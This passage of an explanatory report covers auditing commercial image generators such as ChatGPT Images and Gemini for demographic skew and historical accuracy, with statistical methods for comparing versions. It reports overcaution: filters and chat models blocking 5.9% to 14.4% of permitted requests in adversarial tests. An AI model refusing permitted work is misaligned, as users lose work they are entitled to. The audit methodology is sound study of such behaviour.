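Some prompts, such as "the Founding Fathers as superheroes", are ambiguous because the user has clearly given up realism but may still expect recognisable people. The tester can either exclude such prompts from the accuracy score or accept more than one kind of output, as long as the test plan specifies this beforehand. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić cite research suggesting that users are more receptive to diversity when a picture presents it in an open and authentic context. A product could therefore label the cast as reimagined and offer a historically accurate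 version.

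## Auditing a commercial generator from outside and after updates

A tester has to control the generator to compare results with and without a diversity measure. Outside testers of ChatGPT or Gemini can only send prompts and look at the images that come back. Those images depend on the image model and on everything the company has built around it, and the company can change any part at any time.

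### What an outside tester can't see

A product may rewrite the prompt before it draws anything. Baum and Villasenor could read DALL·E 3's expanded descriptions, so they knew when the word "diverse" had appeared. Newer products do more at this stage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web and turns a basic prompt into a "well-researched and thought-through final image". Unless the product shows the rewritten prompt, a tester can't tell whether a varied set of doctors comes from the image model or from words another model added.

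Safety filters can also change who appears. ChatGPT Images 2.0 checks each request before drawing and each finished picture before the user sees it. Suppose a generator draws 50 pictures of women and 50 of men at a beach, and the filter blocks 20 of the women and 2 of the men because of swimwear. Women then make up 38% of the visible pictures, although the generator was balanced. This is a realistic concern, because earlier work cited by Balestrio found that ChatGPT and Gemini moderated female-specific content more strictly than male-specific content.

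When a generator personalises its images, one tester's results are a poor guide to what other users see. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) mentions personalisation settings and an eventual goal of making pictures "more localized" to each user's location. If a product showed half its users only male doctors and the other half only female ones, a tester with one account would find a total skew that would disappear if results from many accounts were pooled.

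The models also change often. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's technical summaries, lists five Gemini image models dated from September 2025 to October 2026. Companies usually announce a new model, but smaller changes can go unnoticed, so a product can start behaving differently under the same name. OpenAI reports that it has "continuously improved" its image filters since the launch of 4o image generation in 2025, but does not say when each change took effect.

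### Precautions

A tester can't remove these obstacles but can keep them from distorting the results:

1. Use new accounts with no history, turn memory off and start a new chat for every prompt. To study personalisation, set up several accounts that differ in one respect, such as location, and report each account separately.
2. Run the same prompts through the app and through the programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly, and keep the two sets of results apart.
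3. Log the date, model name, mode, language, country and settings for every picture, along with the rewritten prompt if the product returns it.
4. Record every refusal and blocked picture as an outcome.

The API is easier to control, but most people use the app, which may add its own instructions or rewrite the prompt. If the app's images are much more varied than the API's for the same model, the difference probably comes from these additions, though the tester still won't know which one.

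A model name helps identify what was tested, but it isn't enough. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)* gives the identifier "gemini-3.1-flash-image", which contains no date or build number, so the tester has to record the date separately. The mode also affects results. On prompts designed to provoke forbidden pictures, OpenAI found violations in 22.0% of pictures from standard mode and 6.7% from thinking mode, which often turns such a request into a harmless one.

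Image generators can refuse many permitted requests. In OpenAI's 2025 tests with prompts from adversarial testers, the prompt and picture filters blocked 5.9% of permitted requests. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised this to 14.4%. For prompts closer to ordinary use, the rates were 0.4% and 0.7%. A panel of sensitive historical scenes could therefore lose many more pictures to refusals than a panel of dog walkers.

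### Opposite defaults in two products

Balestrio tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 through their APIs, using the versions available on 28 January 2026. Each model generated 400 images for each of the four neutral prompts with the default settings. The Fitzpatrick scale in the table divides skin into six types, starting with the palest.

| | Google's model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
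| Labelled as women | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Labelled white | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Labelled Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Two palest Fitzpatrick types | 55% | 92% |
| Average apparent age | 26.5 | 31.7 |

Google's model drew mostly women for all four prompts, from 86.5% for "a human being" to 99.5% for "someone". OpenAI's model drew mostly women only for "someone".

The gender labels came from DeepFace, which mistook many women for men in pictures from older generators. That error can't explain Google's female majority, which it would reduce. It could exaggerate OpenAI's male majority, but by a limited amount. DeepFace labelled 72.5% of the people OpenAI's generator drew for the prompt "someone" as women, so it must have recognised at least that share of the women in those pictures. If it did no worse on the other prompts, women made up at most about 41% of the people in OpenAI's pictures overall.

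If either company had added a random ethnicity to requests like "a person", far more than 4% of the people would probably have looked non-white. So no effective correction for race was acting on these four prompts, through these APIs, in January 2026. The companies may still correct other prompts, such as those about occupations, or apply a correction only in their apps.

Balestrio suggests Google's female default may be an over-correction of an older male skew. This is a guess, because the study had no uncorrected version of the model for comparison. Training a model towards pictures people find appealing could also favour young women. If Google did tune for gender, the tuning failed on this prompt, because 99.5% women is far from any plausible target.

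The tested models may behave differently now. Google announced the successor to its model on 26 February 2026, less than a month after the test date (Raisinghani (2026), in *Nano Banana 2*).

### Twenty-seven systems, but no shares by race or gender

A much broader audit provides little evidence about these defaults. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, analysed 51,300 faces from 27 systems released between 2022 and 2026, including products from OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and xAI. Of these, 30,240 came from prompts that named a racial or national group, a sex and a job. The prompts for the rest left out one of the three to show what the systems do by default.

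The totals imply that each system drew only 80 pictures from prompts that named no group, and all of those prompts stated a sex. Another 560 per system came from prompts that named a group or nationality but no sex. The researchers were studying how attractive the faces were, and they don't report the race or gender shares in either set. The audit therefore doesn't show which race or gender the systems draw by default, and it can't show whether any of the 27 systems contains a diversity correction. Labelling the roughly 15,000 pictures whose prompts named no sex would fill part of the gap, since every system received the same wording.

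### What OpenAI disclosed in 2025

Developers could answer many of these questions themselves, because they can read the rewritten prompts, count the blocked pictures and run the uncorrected model. OpenAI came closest to doing so in March 2025, when it added 4o image generation to ChatGPT. This model is autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before, whereas DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model. Debiasing methods that intervene during noise removal therefore don't carry over directly. OpenAI planned to reduce the remaining skew through further training, including on more diverse examples.

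OpenAI used prompts such as "a happy person", "a doctor" and "three construction workers", and repeated each one 20 times to measure variety:

| | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men, in pictures of individuals | 86% | 79% |
| Men, in pictures of groups | 61% | 56% |
| White people, individuals | 90% | 67% |
| Black people, individuals | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian people, individuals | 7% | 2% |
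| White people, groups | 81% | 64% |
| Light skin, individuals | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts for individuals that gave more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts for individuals that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% |

OpenAI concluded that the new model was less biased on every metric. For individuals, the total variation distance from equal shares of the test's seven racial groups fell from 0.76 to 0.57, a clear overall improvement. But East Asian people appeared less often, which a single summary number would not show.

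Most prompts must have had a far more lopsided gender split than the overall 79% men and 21% women. If every prompt had the overall split, about 99% of prompts would have produced both genders in 20 pictures, but only 46% did. OpenAI also reports an entropy of 0.27 for gender, on a scale where 1 is an even split. If this is an average over prompts, the rarer gender made up, on average, at most 13.5% of a prompt's pictures. Women could then reach 21% overall only if they were the majority for some prompts.

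Counting the prompts whose images show more than one gender is also a lenient measure, because a prompt that produces women only 5% of the time will still show at least one woman in 64% of batches of 20. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts or a margin of error, so outsiders can't tell how precise these figures are.

A separate test covered prompts with a fixed right answer, such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". DALL·E 3's pictures matched the expected attributes 92% of the time, and the new model's did 97% of the time. OpenAI considers this test "saturated", meaning it has little room left to show improvement, which is a reason to write harder prompts. DALL·E 3 did much worse on DoFaiR's historical events, though the scoring was different.

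### The same product with contradictory results

Outside tests don't always match OpenAI's figures. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) prompted five generators for pictures of CEOs, nurses, software engineers, teachers and athletes. With neutral prompts, DALL·E 3 drew women in 70% of its CEO pictures, and 80% of its CEOs looked Asian. Averaged over the five jobs, 64% of the people were women and 84% were Asian, after the researchers excluded groups other than Asian, Black and white. In OpenAI's own test of DALL·E 3, 86% of the people were men and 90% were white.

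Raza and colleagues generated only ten pictures per prompt, but chance can't explain a difference this large over five jobs. Hidden rewriting of prompts, a change to the product or the choice of prompts might explain it. Their data format records the model, occupation and type of prompt, but not the date or the expanded prompt, so nobody can use it to tell which explanation is right.

They also tried prompts that explicitly asked for diversity. With these prompts, Google's Imagen 4.0 went from showing no women as software engineers to 90% women, and from all white to 10% white. This shows how much a user's instruction can change a product's output, but not whether Google adds its own diversity instruction to prompts.

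OpenAI's 2025 figure of 67% white people and Balestrio's 2026 figure of 96.9% come from different models, prompts and labellers, so they don't show that OpenAI's debiasing got worse. Only a fixed set of prompts, run and labelled the same way each time, could show that.

### Later disclosures

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would use the variety measures as "key metrics" for progress in its work on gender. Its system cards for the next two major releases, the April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and the later *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, contain no such figures. They cover forbidden content, biological risks and ways to identify AI images, but not who appears in the images.

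Google's published results are no more helpful. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) advertises "historically accurate scenes" but includes no measure of the people in them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) repeats the phrase and compares Nano Banana 2, the model it covers, with competing models on visual quality, editing and the factual accuracy of infographics. It mentions an automatic rating of "style diversity", but only for non-natural images.

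Although it publishes no figures, Google DeepMind states on its product page that it evaluates Nano Banana 2 for "representation". According to its *Imagen 4 Model Card*, specialised teams separate from the developers do the same for Imagen 4. A buyer can't learn much from knowing only that a test took place, but outside tests can be more specific. In their proxy audit, Mucher and colleagues found that Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than the other models they tested.

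A useful disclosure would list the kinds of prompts, the number of pictures, the target, the labeller's error rates and the share of refusals. It would also compare results with and without the correction, which outsiders can't do.

### Comparing an old version with a new one

OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 describes a good method for comparing versions. The company ran a fixed set of adversarial prompts on the old and new models and compared the results with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the prompts where the two models' outcomes differ. OpenAI was measuring safety violations, but the method works equally well for historical errors.

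Suppose a tester runs 200 fixed historical prompts once on each version:

| | Right on the new version | Wrong on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the old version | 172 | 16 |
| Wrong on the old version | 4 | 8 |

Failures rise from 12 to 24. The 172 prompts that both versions got right and the eight that both got wrong reveal nothing about which version is better, so the test uses the other 20. If the versions were equally good, each of those 20 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 is

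2 × (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ = 0.012

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways 20 coins can land with 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 heads, and the factor of 2 covers a split in the other direction. A result this uneven would be unusual by chance, so the new version is probably worse on these prompts. A test that treated the two runs as unrelated samples would give a p of about 0.05, because it would ignore that both versions were given the same prompts.

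The tester should also report the size of the change, which here is a 6 percentage point rise in the failure rate, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 10 points.

Testing many categories at once weakens the evidence. OpenAI's comparison covers nine policy areas and an overall total, each with three outcomes and two new models. That makes 60 tests, and the comparison doesn't adjust for their number. Even if nothing had changed, about three of them could have p-values below 0.05 by chance. A tester can avoid this by naming the main comparison in advance.

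The result also doesn't show the cause. Alvero and colleagues point out that a new release can differ in training data, filtering, design and tuning towards users' preferences all at once. A rise in historical inaccuracies may come from stronger diversity tuning or from a rewriting step that handles dates badly.

Their audit also shows why automatic labels need human checks. Midjourney's faces scored as more attractive than those in real photographs. Across three versions, that gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations in automated scores but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale in human ratings. A program that labels gender or race could likewise react differently to the style of newer pictures. The tester should save the old pictures, mix them with the new ones and have the same labeller go through the whole batch without being told which version each came from. People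 should then check a sample from both versions.

### Several pictures per prompt

One picture per prompt is enough for the overall test, but it can't show which prompts got worse. A prompt that fails 30% of the time on both versions will fail on exactly one of them in 42% of comparisons. Some of the 16 new failures are probably due to chance.

Generating ten pictures per prompt on each version reduces the random variation in the comparison. If all 200 prompts fail 10% of the time on both versions, the difference between the two overall failure rates has a standard error of 3 percentage points with one picture per prompt, but just under 1 point with ten.

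The tester then compares the versions as follows:

1. Calculate each prompt's failure rate on each version.
2. Subtract the old rate from the new one, and average the 200 differences.
3. Have a program randomly swap "old" and "new" for each prompt, thousands of times, and count how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

The tester can compare the old and new versions prompt by prompt, since pictures from the same prompt tend to fail together. For neutral prompts, the tester can measure how far each prompt's results are from the target instead of how often they fail, using the same number of pictures from each version.

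A single prompt might fail one time in ten on the old version and seven times in ten on the new. That difference has a p-value of about 0.02, but a panel of 200 prompts could produce a few like it by chance. Generating a fresh batch of pictures for those prompts will show which changes are real. Spreading the pictures over several days and accounts also helps, since a company may give different users different versions while it introduces an update.

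### Keeping part of the panel secret

A fixed panel of prompts lets auditors compare versions of a generator, but it becomes less useful once the developer knows the prompts. Engineers can correct the outputs for those prompts one by one, or the prompts can end up in training data by accident.

A partly secret panel can show whether an update fixed only the publicly known prompts. Suppose 100 prompts are public and 100 are secret, and the old version fails on 12 in each half. After an update, it fails on two of the public prompts and 11 of the secret ones. If the new version were equally likely to fail on either half, a gap this wide would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so the update probably fixed little beyond the public prompts.

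Secret test prompts gradually stop being secret, because every prompt sent to a commercial product reaches the company that runs it. The tester therefore has to replace some of them in each round. If the new prompts happen to be harder, the product will seem to have got worse. One solution is to write a pool of 1,000 prompts at the start and draw each round's replacements from it at random. If the old version is still available, the tester can also run the replacements on it. The tester can publish retired prompts so that other people can check the earlier results.

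The pool of test prompts should include unusual requests. Google DeepMind checks new image models against "popular use cases" from earlier ones, which helps catch failures on common prompts but may miss a new failure on a rare one. The tester also has to review which outputs count as correct before each round, because the answer to a prompt such as "the current prime minister of Japan" can change between two tests even if the generator doesn't.
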